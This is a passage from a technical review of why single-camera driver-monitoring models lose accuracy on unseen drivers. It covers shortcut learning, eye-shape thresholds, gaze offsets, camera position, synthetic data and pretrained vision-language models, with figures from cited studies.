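No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give seen-driver, unseen-driver and fine-tuned scores for the same single camera. A developer deciding whether to adapt the model to each driver needs all three, and can get them from the same test images by filming every test driver in two sessions and testing on the later one. The unseen-driver score comes from a model trained without that person, and the fine-tuned score comes from the same model after further training on the earlier session. The seen-driver score comes from another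 shared model, trained with the earlier session included. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for recognising driving styles, likewise uses different drives to introduce each of its 53 held-out drivers to the model and to test it.

### Is it a collapse?

"Collapse" is too strong a word for most of the camera results, because it suggests a model that is useless on new drivers. The gaze network whose accuracy fell to 82.5% was choosing among seven classes, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Kose and colleagues' model stayed above 92% with ten classes.

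The same results look much worse as error rates. The gaze network's errors rose about thirteenfold, from 1.3 to 17.5 per 100 images, and errors in the 31-driver study rose about eightfold, from 0.9% to 7.3%. A driver will notice eight times as many false alarms, even if accuracy has dropped by only six points.

The loss on new drivers also varies with the network and the image it receives. On the same three unseen people, the 16 combinations in the gaze study scored between 62% and 95%. The weakest was an older network that received a wide view of the driver and cabin. The strongest was a different network that received only the upper half of the face, which showed the eyes in more detail.

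Ahsani and Khalaj's single-camera system scored a macro-F1 of 0.82 in a test on both unseen drivers and unseen vehicles. This is a useful contrast to the large drops, because it shows that a model can work reasonably well on new people in new cars. They give no score for seen drivers, so the result doesn't show how much better the model would do on familiar ones. They also don't give the number of drivers, which matters more than the number of images because their roughly 800,000 images could come from 50 people or 5,000.

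0.82 is not yet high for a driver who has to live with the warnings. The same system raised 0.30 false alerts a minute, or 18 an hour, on stretches without the behaviour in question. A limit of one false alarm per five hours, the example used earlier for F, would be 90 times stricter.

The studies with better results did not always train on more drivers. The gaze study reached 95% after training on seven people, while Mofid and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.662 after training on 21. The task probably matters a great deal. Looking at the right-hand window usually involves a visible turn of the head, whereas stress may hardly show in a picture. The labelling methods also differed. An expert labelled the gaze images one by one, while Gül and colleagues labelled every moment of a recording with the state they had tried to induce. Duan and colleagues report a substantial number of wrong labels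 in the 31-driver dataset, which would lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect model.

The effect of staging is less clear. People who act out a phone call may all do it in much the same way, which would make unseen drivers look easier than they are. Yet the gaze data came from natural driving and gave one of the best results. The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures cannot show which difference matters. A developer can test the effect of the number of drivers directly by training on 10, 20 and 40 people with the same total number of images and scoring each model on the same unseen drivers.

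### A new driver or a new car

Some of the largest reported drops in performance come from tests that changed much more than the driver. In *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on people in a stationary car surrounded by screens and tested it on seven people in a car driving itself along a test lane. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 46.6%.

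The road test differed from the training data in its drivers, car, camera, lighting and vehicle movement. It also included reading a book, an activity missing from the training data. The 39-point drop is good evidence that a simulator score does not carry over to the road, but it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the change of drivers.

The results for each activity are more informative than the average. Accuracy on drinking fell from 100% to 60.4%, and on talking on the phone from 52.9% to 8.5%. The model classed 46% of the phone-call samples as driving or sitting still, an error that would leave a driver without a warning. For one participant, though, it recognised talking on the phone better than other phone use, the reverse of the overall pattern. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues take this as a sign that individual appearance and habits matter too.

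Cross-dataset tests, in which a model trained on one dataset is scored on another, have the same limitation. Duan and colleagues trained a standard network on State Farm images. It was 90.4% accurate on State Farm's test images, 48.5% on the 31-driver dataset and 49.1% on a reduced version of a third. Zandamela (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance in Distracted Driver Detection using Body Part Activity Recognition*, trained several kinds of model on three image datasets in turn and also found that they generalised poorly, especially networks that used the whole image. A cross-dataset test is a demanding check before deployment, because a customer's car will also differ from the training data in many ways at once, but the developer has to separate those differences to find out what to fix.

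### Changing one factor at a time

*100-Driver*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes the dataset best suited to measuring performance on unseen drivers. It has about 470,000 images of 100 people in five vehicles, covering normal driving and 21 distractions. Four cameras filmed each person at once, in colour by day and in infrared at night. A safety officer in the car told drivers which behaviour to perform but not how.

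Wang and colleagues split the data by driver. For daytime, they used 47 people for training, 6 for tuning and 12 for testing. Their ordinary test therefore uses unseen drivers, and their other tests add a further change. The table shows the comparisons a developer would want, giving the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, when trained on data from camera 1, at the front left.

| Factor | Starting point | Changed to | Accuracy |
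|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Training drivers, new session | Unseen drivers | Not measured → 71.5% |
| Camera position | Unseen drivers, camera 1 | Same drivers, cameras 2, 3 and 4 | 71.5% → 50.1%, 18.4%, 6.1% |
| Vehicle | Unseen drivers, Mazda | Hyundai, Ankai, Lynk & Co | 54.9% → 27.7%, 12.3%, 29.6% |
| Light and image type | Day, colour | Night, infrared | "Very poor" at night |

The camera comparison is the cleanest because the cameras recorded the same people performing the same actions. The model's accuracy collapsed to 6.1% on camera 4, which views the driver from the right-hand side. Guessing among the 22 classes would be right about 4.5% of the time. The side view is not harder in itself, since a model trained on camera 4 was 77.3% accurate on that camera, compared with 71.5% for the model trained and tested on camera 1.

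A carmaker knows which vehicle the monitor will go into, and can respond to this by fixing the camera's position and training on images from that position. It can't control who will drive, so the loss on new drivers may be harder to remove, even if it is smaller.

Calculating the unseen-driver gap requires the figure missing from the first row, which a developer could measure with the data. About a quarter of the daytime drivers were recorded in more than one period, often with different clothes and light. The developer could train on one period from some of these drivers, test on another period from the same drivers, and compare the result with the score on unseen drivers. Both tests would have to use the same camera and vehicle.

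The vehicle comparison is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues added two of the five vehicles partway through and recruited new participants for them, so the drivers often differ along with the vehicle. The starting score of 54.9% also comes from only five unseen drivers. It would be better to film the same unseen drivers in both vehicles. *DriveDNA* has a separate split for this purpose, with people recorded in more than one vehicle.

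The night recordings differ from the day recordings in both lighting and image type. Infrared recordings made by day would separate the two effects, and would also be closer to what production monitors record. Seventeen people took part in both the day and night recordings. If one of them is in the daytime training set, that person's night images cannot be used to test performance on unseen drivers.

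Changing one factor at a time shows which changes reduce accuracy, but their combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate losses. A new driver and a dark cabin might each cause a tolerable number of misses alone but many together. The final test should therefore combine the conditions of customer use, with unseen drivers in the production vehicle, by day and by night, and the camera where the factory will install it.

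## Why a single-camera model fails on a new driver

A drop in accuracy on unseen drivers can come from the training data, the camera position, or the driver's face shape, eye anatomy or habits. Each cause produces a different pattern of errors. Training on more people helps with only some of these causes, so a developer needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy.

### The model responds to who the driver is

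A picture of someone holding a phone also shows their hair, clothes, build and glasses. These fill far more of the image than the phone does, and they barely change from one frame to the next. If a model's embeddings depend mostly on these features, two pictures of the same person will get similar embeddings whatever the person is doing.

In *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling*, Miyata, Miyata and Morris found this pattern in CLIP. They plotted the embeddings of a random 30% of the test images from SAM-DD, a Singapore dataset with ten activity classes, on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar embeddings close together. A few activities formed small clusters, but most points grouped by driver. The embeddings of the written descriptions lay in one narrow region, so a small shift in an image's embedding could change which description was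 closest.

When driver Val13 was texting with the right hand, touching hair or reaching behind, the CLIP-based detector classed 93.3% of the images as safe, so they would trigger no warning. Across all drivers and all nine distracted classes, it missed 32.6% of distracted images.

The map suggests that identity caused the errors but doesn't prove it. Flattening hundreds of numbers into two distorts distances, and images of one driver may also share lighting and seat position. Miyata and colleagues blame both the driver's appearance and the imaging conditions. Their correction, which includes subtracting each driver's average embedding, raised accuracy on Val13's three classes to 94.4%. But subtraction without their changes to the written descriptions lowered accuracy over the whole dataset from 66.5% to 52.5%, so identity is only part of the explanation.

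A developer can check the full embeddings more directly by finding, for each test image, the most similar image from a different recording. The developer then counts how often that image shows the same person doing something else and how often it shows another person doing the same thing. If the first count is much higher, the embeddings mostly encode the person. To find out whether this affects the warnings, the developer can film the same person doing the same activity in a different jacket, or with and without glasses. If the model's output changes with the jacket or glasses, the model is using them to recognise the activity.

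The CLIP-based detector had no training on driver images, and its general training made it sensitive to whatever stands out in a picture. A model trained on drivers can develop the same fault through shortcut learning, relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use.

Training on many frames of few drivers encourages a model to learn shortcuts. Suppose a developer records 20 people in everyday driving, and only four of them use a phone. If half of all people have some visible trait, such as a dark top, the chance that the four phone users all have it or all lack it is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. Among 50 independent traits like this, about six will match in all four phone users by luck, and the model can use any of them as evidence of a phone. Recording another 100,000 frames of the same people in the same clothes doesn't remove these coincidences. With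 20 phone users instead of four, the chance for each trait falls to about 1 in 520,000.

Staged datasets avoid this problem if everyone performs every activity, because the driver's identity then doesn't help predict the label. The model can still learn a separate rule for each person, such as "this driver's right elbow covers the seat belt when he is on the phone". State Farm's 26 drivers and ten activities make only 260 combinations, each with dozens of similar images, and a model with millions of parameters can learn each combination separately. The model has no such rules for a new driver, so it may apply those of whichever training driver looks most similar.

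A model that relies on shortcuts tends to make almost no errors on its training drivers but many on unseen ones, with the errors concentrated in a few people. One way to check for shortcuts is to mask the hands and the phone in test images of the training drivers and measure how far accuracy on phone use falls. If it hardly falls, the model was relying on something else. *C-DIRA* attributes poor generalisation to a similar cause and trains its model to suppress differences in drivers' appearance.

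### Open eyes that measure as closed

Shortcuts affect learned classifiers. Fixed rules can fail on a new face for a simpler reason, which is that people's eyes have different shapes. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) uses six landmarks around the eye:

EAR = (‖p₂ − p₆‖ + ‖p₃ − p₅‖) / (2 × ‖p₁ − p₄‖)

Here p₁ and p₄ are the corners of the eye, p₂ and p₃ are points on the upper lid, and p₆ and p₅ are the points below them on the lower lid. The double bars mean the distance between two points in the image. An eye that is 30 mm wide and 6 mm open at both pairs of lid points has an EAR of (6 + 6)/(2 × 30), or 0.20.

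Suppose a monitor treats eyes as closed when their measured openness is below 0.20. One driver's open eyes measure 0.21, and a second driver's measure 0.32. The first driver's eyes count as closed once the lids droop by 5%, while the second driver's lids have to droop by more than 37%. No single threshold suits both drivers. Lowering it to 0.15 would allow the first driver's lids to droop by almost 29% before the eyes counted as closed, but the second driver's eyes would then have to be more than half closed.

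The same problem affects yawn detection, which many monitors base on the ratio of mouth height to width. Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* by comparing fixed thresholds with personal ones. The fixed eye threshold classed 89.0% of open eyes correctly, and the personal one 98.9%. For yawns, the figures were 92.5% and 98.4%.

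This is good evidence that a fixed threshold misjudges some people's open eyes, but the comparison overstates the benefit of a personal threshold. Overall accuracy on eyes rose only from 91.70% to 93.23%. If the test had equal numbers of open and closed eyes, accuracy on closed eyes must have fallen from 95% to roughly 88%. Some of the improvement on open eyes may therefore come from a lower average threshold, which would have reduced false alarms without any personal adjustment.

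Drivers have reported this fault in production cars. Carscoops' *Some cars driver monitoring systems think Chinese drivers are asleep* (2022) describes complaints from XPeng owners that the monitor mistook their naturally narrower eyes for closed ones. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reports that XPeng said it was addressing one such complaint. It also reports that a car commentator had the same problem with General Motors, Nio and Voyah vehicles, and that the Voyah blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake.

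A later case comes close to a controlled comparison. *AI Sends Multiple Alerts After Misreading Chinese Man Small Eye* (Sruti, 2025) reports that on 18 June 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 Max repeatedly warned a driver in Zhejiang named Li to focus on driving although he was wide awake. Must Share News' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* adds that he sometimes got more than 20 alerts in one trip, while his sister had no such problem in the same car. That rules out a broken camera or another fault in that car, but it doesn't isolate eye shape, because the two may also differ in height and posture. Xiaomi's customer service called the alerts a normal response and said Li could switch them off.

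News reports cannot show how common such errors are, because they rarely cover drivers for whom the monitor works. Controlled studies of error by population group are few, and most are several years old. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) used a more representative dataset to test models trained on public datasets. Models trained on two of the public datasets were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third did well on average but failed systematically on certain groups. The paper concludes that models trained on such data generalise poorly to dark-skinned people.

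The 50% figure is weak evidence about skin tone alone, because a new dataset may also bring new cameras, lighting and ways of acting drowsy. The third result is more convincing, since the model worked on some people in the new dataset and not on others. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) supports the idea that missing training data was the cause, because a method aimed at the groups under-represented in training improved detection across all groups. Neither result establishes how large the problem is in today's cars. Production monitors mostly use near-infrared light, in which skin tones differ less than in visible light. However, Deans and colleagues list skin colour, narrow eye openings, glasses and facial hair among the factors that can cause problems for camera-based systems.

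The evidence is mixed on whether these models work worse for older drivers. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) cites one study whose model worked better on people over 40 and another whose model worked worse on older people. The first model also used signals other than the driver's appearance, which may explain the difference. The RVS-350, an aftermarket fatigue monitor described by Deans and colleagues, excludes many older drivers because it does not work for people with "only one eye, white eyebrows, rough scars or wrinkles around eyebrows".

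Glasses have a more consistent effect. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* cites seven studies that found lower accuracy for people who wear them. The same review notes that most studies used people of a single ethnicity and that many did not report ethnicity, so a large difference between ethnic groups could have gone undetected.

For other face coverings, most of the available evidence comes from warnings in owner's manuals, which give no error rates. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car itself in some conditions, will not switch on if the driver's glasses are extremely dark or block infrared light. The manual for a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise says that hats, sunglasses and some clothing may interfere with the camera. Staying off is reasonable for an optional function, but a distraction warning that stops working for the same reason leaves the driver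 unprotected.

When a new driver gets many drowsiness alerts, the developer should first draw the landmarks on the images. If the landmarks sit correctly on the eyelids but the eye aspect ratio is low even when the driver is alert, the threshold is wrong for that person. If the landmarks sit off the eyelids, the landmark model has failed on that face, and changing the threshold would only hide the fault. The developer can then compare results across groups of drivers to see whether this driver is an isolated case or one of many.

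### The same eye from another angle

The eye aspect ratio also depends on where the camera is. It is calculated from distances in a flat image, which shrink when the face turns or tilts away. A tall driver filmed from below can therefore have a different ratio from a short driver with identical eyes.

Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025), in *Blinking Beyond EAR*, propose measuring the angle between the eyelids instead of the eye aspect ratio (EAR). Their software estimates each landmark's position in three dimensions, fits a plane to each eyelid and calculates the angle between the two planes. It gives more weight to the eye that the camera sees better. To test the measure, they moved a virtual camera around a computer-generated head whose eyelids were fixed 60 degrees apart. The eyelid angle varied much less than the EAR. Its average error was 2.8 degrees when the camera moved vertically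 and 3.3 degrees when it moved horizontally.

The measure is least reliable when the eye is nearly shut, which is when drowsiness detection most depends on it. With the lids fully closed and the face turned by up to 40 degrees, the average error was 18.3 degrees. Wolter and colleagues count an eye as closed below 20 degrees. Some readings must have been above that threshold, because the measurement of a closed eye can only be too high and the mean squared error was 442, when it could not have exceeded 400 if every reading were 20 degrees or less. In those positions, their software would count a sleeping driver's eyes as open.

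The test also used only one artificial face. It showed that the measure works when the camera angle changes, but a person with naturally narrow eyes will still have a smaller eyelid angle than other people. A developer can separate the effects of viewing angle and eye shape by having a driver hold a normal, alert expression while turning and tilting their head. If the measured opening changes with the head's position, the cause is the viewing angle, and if it is low in every position, the cause is the shape of the eye.

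### The line of sight and the visible eye

A single-camera model misjudges a new driver's gaze because an ordinary image doesn't show the fovea, the small spot on the retina where vision is sharpest. The line of sight runs from the fovea to the object being viewed. Software can estimate the eye's axis of symmetry from the iris and pupil, but the fovea sits slightly to one side of that axis. The angle between the axis and the line of sight is typically around five degrees, mostly sideways, and it varies between people. A model trained on many drivers can learn the average angle, but its gaze estimate for a new driver will be wrong by the difference between that driver's angle and the average.

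Suppose the monitor measures one driver's gaze three degrees too low. Under the ADDW rules, the region that requires a warning begins 30 degrees below eye level. If the driver looks at a display 28 degrees down, the monitor measures 31 and the timer runs, although the gaze is outside the region. If the error goes the other way, the monitor measures a gaze at a phone 32 degrees down as 29, and the driver can stare at the phone for a minute without a warning. Three degrees of vertical error would be a lot for the eye alone, because most of the anatomical offset is sideways, but errors in head pose can add to it.

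On a dashboard 70 cm away that squarely faces the driver, a three-degree gaze error shifts the measured gaze point by 70 × tan 3°, or about 3.7 cm. That is enough to put it on the wrong row of controls. The shift is larger if the driver sees the surface at a slant.

A constant error does more harm than a random one of the same size. If the measured gaze scatters around the true direction by six degrees, independently in each frame, the average of the 105 frames recorded in 3.5 seconds at 30 images a second has an error of only 6/√105, or about 0.6 degrees. Consecutive frames tend to share errors, so the real improvement is smaller, but averaging still helps. It does not reduce a three-degree offset that is present in every frame.

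The best gaze models still have errors larger than this. *SGAP-Gaze* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2026) trained a model on 17 drivers, used five more for tuning and tested it on six unseen ones. With only the face image, the model's average error was 6.04 degrees, compared with 6.18 degrees for the best earlier method tested. That average combines constant and random errors, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the anatomy of the eye.

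A test in a parked car can separate a driver's offset from noise. Each test driver looks at several marked points, a few times each. The driver's average error, including its direction, is the offset, and the scatter around that average is noise. If the error has roughly the same size and direction at every point, it probably comes from an eye-axis offset, but if it changes with the position of the point, it more likely comes from a wrong estimate of where the driver's head is.

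### Posture, glances and signs of sleepiness

A monitor that measures gaze angle perfectly can still give a wrong warning if it misjudges where the driver's eyes are. The European Commission measures the 30-degree boundary from a fixed point in the vehicle's design, 635 mm above a reference point on the driver's seat. In the official test, the driver's eyes may be up to 50 mm above or below this point and up to 100 mm in front of or behind it, unless the manufacturer chooses another standard that covers a similar or larger area.

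At a distance of 70 cm, a limit of 30 degrees downward puts the boundary about 40 cm below the design point. To see the same spot, a driver whose eyes are 5 cm higher has to look 33 degrees down, and one whose eyes are 5 cm lower has to look only 27 degrees down. A monitor that applies the 30-degree limit to the gaze angle without allowing for eye height will be about three degrees off for both drivers, in opposite directions. Repeating the test on the same person with the seat raised and lowered would confirm this cause, because an error from posture would change with the seat while an eye-axis offset would stay the same.

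Posture also affects rules for detecting a drooping head. Ersoy and colleagues' system warns the driver when the vertical distance between the tip of the nose and the eyes passes a limit. Someone who normally drives with a lowered chin starts out closer to that limit, just as a driver with narrow eyes starts out closer to the eye threshold.

Drivers also differ in how they glance: some turn their head to look at a mirror or a screen, while others move little more than their eyes. This matters most when the camera cannot see the iris. Sharma and Chakraborty found that many of their largest errors occurred when motion blur, poor light, reflections on glasses or a blink hid the iris, leaving the model to rely on head direction. Head direction is a fair substitute if the driver turns their head. But if a driver looks down at a phone with the eyes alone, the head still points at the road, and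 the monitor may miss the glance.

The model will also be less accurate for drivers who often look far to the side. Sharma and Chakraborty divided the view of the road into seven vertical strips and measured the errors of a version of the model that also used an image of the road. The driver was looking at the central strip in 67% of the test images, and the average error there was 83 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. The two outermost strips together held less than 1% of the images and had average errors of 328 and 353 pixels. One likely reason is that the training data had few examples of these glances, and the iris is also harder to see when the eyes turn far to the side. Developers should therefore compare drivers on the same glance targets, because otherwise they may mistake the effect of where drivers tend to look for an effect of their faces.

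Signs of sleepiness vary at least as much. Wolter and colleagues note that age, resistance to fatigue and habitual blink rate affect a person's normal eyelid measurements. One person's blinks might last 150 milliseconds when alert and 250 when drowsy, and another's 250 when alert and 350 when drowsy. Both people's blinks lengthen by 100 milliseconds, but a 250-millisecond blink indicates drowsiness in the first person and alertness in the second.

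Wolter and colleagues used blink measurements to classify people who were not in the training data, and separated alert from drowsy videos with 80.4% accuracy. When they added an intermediate state, accuracy fell to 52.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Some of the loss came from the videos' frame rates, which ranged from 12 to 30 frames a second, because blink measurements depend on frame rate. On simulated blinks, the measured time for the lids to close was 32% shorter at 50 frames a second than at 30. Lower accuracy on new drivers can therefore come from differences between cameras as well as between people.

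A model can fail on a new driver because drivers differ in their normal behaviour or because the measurement is too poor to show drowsiness. A developer can tell which by recording each test driver both alert and drowsy with one camera at one frame rate. If the two states separate well for each driver but overlap when the developer pools everyone's measurements, the drivers differ in their normal behaviour. If the states overlap even within one driver, the measurement is too poor to show drowsiness in that person, and knowing what is normal for them will not help much.

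### What one camera cannot see

Some failures on a new driver come from having a single view. In the simplest case, a hand, a sleeve or the rim of the steering wheel blocks the camera's view of the face. How often this happens depends on how the person sits and steers. A second camera elsewhere in the cabin may still have a clear view, but if it also relies on infrared light, it won't help with sunglasses that block infrared.

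A developer can measure occlusion by recording the share of frames in which the software finds a face, which Wolter and colleagues call the detection ratio. If a driver has a low ratio and many misses, the camera probably can't see their face well enough. Frames without a detected face have to stay in the results. Wolter and colleagues left one participant out of their drowsiness test because the face was too small in the picture. That is reasonable when studying a new measure, but a safety test would count that person as a driver for whom the monitor failed.

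A single image also lacks depth, because a large face far from the camera and a small face close to it can look the same size. If the software assumes an average head width, a driver with a head 5% wider who sits 70 cm from the camera will seem to be only about 67 cm away. An error of this size moves the 30-degree boundary by about one degree. Two cameras a known distance apart, or a depth sensor, can measure the driver's position directly. Estimating three-dimensional landmarks from one image, as the eyelid-angle software does, relies on learned assumptions about how faces are usually shaped, which may be wrong for the new driver.

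Finally, the driver's hands may be outside the picture. A camera that shows the eyes in enough detail may not show the lap, where many people hold a phone. The monitor then has to infer the activity from the driver's head and body, which is harder than recognising an object. Even after their correction, Miyata and colleagues detected 99.8% of images of drinking but only 51.3% of reaching behind and 30.7% of dropping the head. To find out how many misses have this cause, testers can film the test drives with an extra camera that covers the hands and count the misses in which only that camera shows the phone.

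The other causes would remain with several cameras. More cameras can improve the estimate of the eye's axis, but none can image the fovea, so the personal offset is still unknown. Narrow eyes look narrow from every angle, and an extra view cannot show whether a blink of 250 milliseconds is normal for this driver. Extra cameras don't remove shortcuts either, because they only add more images of the same people.

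## Improving the shared model without data from the new driver

A developer can first try to improve the shared model, the single set of parameters that every driver gets. Improvements to this model work from the first trip and require no recording of the car's owner. Each method addresses some causes of failure but not others.

| Remedy | Can help with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More and more varied drivers | Shortcuts; faces, glasses and postures missing from training | Personal gaze offset, blocked views |
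| Synthetic people | Rare face shapes, seat heights and camera angles | Real signs of sleepiness |
| Large pretrained model | Shortcuts learned from a few training drivers | Whatever one image cannot show |
| Removing camera or identity information | Changed camera position, reliance on appearance | Differences in what is normal for each driver |
| More cameras or sensors | Blocked views, hands outside the picture, missing depth | Personal gaze offset, personal blink habits |

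Much of the published evidence concerns a change of camera. It supports conclusions about new drivers only indirectly.

### More drivers, and more varied ones

Extra frames of the same people add little because they repeat the same face, seat position and habits. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If a developer has D drivers with n frames each, and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same driver, then for estimating an average the data are worth about

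Dn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 20 drivers, 1,000 frames each and a ρ of 0.5, the 20,000 frames are worth about 40. Recording 2,000 frames of each driver leaves the figure at about 40, while doubling the number of drivers raises it to 80. A network learns something more complicated than an average, but it faces the same repetition.

Altered copies of existing recordings have the same limit. They stop a model from neglecting a rare activity, but they add no new people. Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, had only 13 clips of people handling a magazine and brought the class up to 60 by reusing parts of other recordings and by changing the brightness, blur and rotation of clips.

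The most useful evidence would be a curve of error on unseen drivers against the number of training drivers, but such curves are hard to find for driver monitoring. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* lists the number and diversity of subjects among the factors that affect reported accuracy, but notes that many studies put parts of each person's data in both the training and test sets. Comparing small studies with large ones therefore doesn't show how error on unseen drivers changes as training drivers are added.

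A developer who draws the curve from their own data should be cautious about extending it. Suppose the monitor misses 20%, 14% and about 10% of dangerous states with 10, 20 and 40 training drivers. If every doubling keeps cutting misses by 30%, nearly 900 drivers would bring the rate down to 2%. But if 8% of dangerous states would be missed however many drivers were added, and each doubling halves only the remaining misses, the rates would be 20%, 14% and 11%, and would never fall below 8%. At 40 drivers the two curves are about one percentage point apart, a difference that a test on a few dozen people could easily fail to detect.

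In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 197 hours of everyday driving by an unusually large group of 162 drivers, with 96 for training, 17 for tuning and 49 for testing. Their model receives the positions of body points such as the head and wrists instead of pixels, which keeps clothes and skin out of its input. In one experiment, they pretrained a model on 3.4 million frames of posture from this dataset, then trained it to forecast posture on a public dataset with 1,884 training clips. Pretraining reduced the average error from 48.60 to 48.05 pixels, or about 1%. Predicting movement away from the last observed posture, instead of absolute positions, reduced the error by 3.87 pixels, seven times as much as pretraining did.

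The experiment tested posture forecasting, which differs from distraction detection, and there was little room for improvement because assuming that the driver would not move at all already gave an error of 52.89 pixels. Still, the result is a reason to check how the model represents the driver before spending the whole budget on data.

Getting a varied set of training drivers takes planning as well as a large sample. If 2% of drivers have some trait that causes the monitor to make errors, a random sample of 100 people will contain two of them on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. A developer who already knows that narrow eye openings, thick glasses or a low seating position cause errors can specifically recruit drivers with those traits.

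### Synthetic faces and bodies

Computer graphics can supply training images of people who are hard to recruit. *Virtual passengers for real car solutions* (2022) points out that synthetic data do not require privacy agreements, a vehicle or real cameras. The labels can also be exact, because the software that draws an eye sets its gaze direction and lid opening. It can also set the angle between the eye's axis and its line of sight, which no annotator could read from a photograph.

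*Towards In-Vehicle Multi-Task Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) describes several such datasets. One has 10,000 images of a driver in different positions and lighting, and another shows drivers and passengers of various races and ages wearing different items on their heads or faces.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real drivers. *DFKI Cabin Simulator* (2020) trained a detector on 10,000 synthetic depth images and tested it on real ones, where it found people with an average precision of 88.6%. The real recording had one person in the driving seat, so the test could not show whether the detector works equally well for everyone. Finding a person is also much easier than judging whether their eyes are closing, and depth images lack the skin texture and reflections that make a rendered face look different from a filmed one.

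Synthetic people differ only in the ways their designers thought of. This is acceptable for geometry, such as eye shape or seat height, but it is a serious limitation for drowsiness, because an animator, like an actor, has to decide what sleepiness looks like. A developer can measure the benefit of synthetic images by training two models on the same real drivers, adding the images to one model's training data, and testing both on unseen real drivers who have the traits the images were meant to cover.

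### Large pretrained models

A large pretrained model has already learned from far more people and scenes than any driver dataset contains, and the developer has to decide how much of it to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of it, while probing freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small final part. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is in between, inserting small trainable modules into the frozen model. Probing is attractive when there are few training drivers, because a small final part has less capacity to memorise them.

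Ponbagavathi, Peng and Roitberg (2025), in *T-MASK*, compared these options on Drive&Act, a dataset of 15 drivers and 34 activities filmed in near-infrared from several positions. They trained on one camera view and tested on that view and others. Besides CLIP, they used DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Pretraining | Parameters trained | Trained view | Other views |
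|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with T-MASK | DINOv2 | 2.6 million | 78.96 | 27.51 |
| Same probe without T-MASK | DINOv2 | 2.6 million | 78.55 | 26.28 |
| Full fine-tuning (Video Swin) | Human-action videos | 88 million | 72.88 | 26.44 |
| Probe with T-MASK | CLIP | 2.6 million | 65.05 | 26.09 |
| Inserted modules (M2-CLIP) | CLIP | 14.8 million | 75.85 | 24.52 |

The first and third rows differ in pretrained model as well as method, so the probe's advantage over full fine-tuning may not be due to probing. When the probe and the inserted modules both start from CLIP, the probe is almost 11 points worse on the trained view and slightly better on the others. The choice of pretrained model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between probing and fine-tuning. No method came close to working from a new camera position.

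T-MASK filters the image patches that reach the probe. The pretrained model divides each frame into patches and computes an embedding for each one. T-MASK keeps the whole first frame, then hides any patch whose embedding hardly changes from one frame to the next. The probe can then use moving hands and objects instead of the seat and dashboard. Hiding a similar share of patches at random reduced accuracy, so the choice of patches matters. The filter might also hide a driver's shirt or glasses, which change little between frames. But it might equally hide a driver who is asleep or staring motionless at a phone, and a developer would need to test for that.

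Ponbagavathi and colleagues use the dataset's existing splits and do not say whether the same drivers appear in both the training and test data, so 78.96% cannot be taken as a score for unseen drivers. They also found that DINOv2's unmodified embeddings grouped strongly by camera view, much as CLIP's embeddings grouped by driver in the study described earlier. Pretraining on a huge variety of images evidently does not stop embeddings from reflecting details irrelevant to the task.

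Lerch and colleagues tested whether training on one driver dataset helps on another. They rewrote Drive&Act's labels as sentences, such as one describing the driver taking a bottle from the passenger footwell, and fine-tuned the vision-language model InternVideo2.5 to produce them. Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on a second dataset of distracted driving, which it had not been trained on, from 66.12 to 76.33 out of 100.

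The whole gain in the score came from completeness (45.10 to 66.25), relevance (61.15 to 73.65) and conciseness (86.88 to 94.38), while accuracy went from 71.35 to 71.04. The model had learned to write fuller and tidier descriptions, but not to recognise more accurately what drivers were doing. Another language model, GPT-4o, awarded the scores, which adds some uncertainty. On Drive&Act's own broad descriptions, accuracy rose from 49.84 to 90.49, so the fine-tuning had worked well for the dataset it used.

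In a trial on 1,428 clips, Lerch and colleagues also found that such a model scored 87.49 on average when they froze its image-reading part and 33.06 when they trained every part. A developer with little data could make the model much worse by fine-tuning all of it.

General models can also answer questions about a driver without being trained on driver data, which is called zero-shot use. Yang and colleagues compared three general models with a small model trained on their own acted clips, using different people for training and testing.

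| Model | Fatigue, accuracy (%) | Distraction, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.89 | 49.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 41.41 | 37.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.08 | 61.17 |
| Small trained model | 84.58 | 81.06 |

The small model had an advantage because it had learned from clips with the same camera and style of acting as the test clips. The test also probably covered only two or three people, since the dataset had 25 participants and 10% of the data was used for testing.

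*DSBench* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer general models, including Seed-1.6 and Qwen3-VL-plus, on 3,000 questions about risks inside and outside the car. The best score on driver attention was 62.17, from Qwen-VL-max, while GPT-4o scored 54.06. Larger models were not reliably better. Versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 38.93, 49.17 and 27.08. After fine-tuning on driving-safety questions, the 7-billion version's average over all topics rose from 32.96 to 68.4, higher than any general model's average. However, the fine-tuning and test questions came from the same collection, which favours the fine-tuned model.

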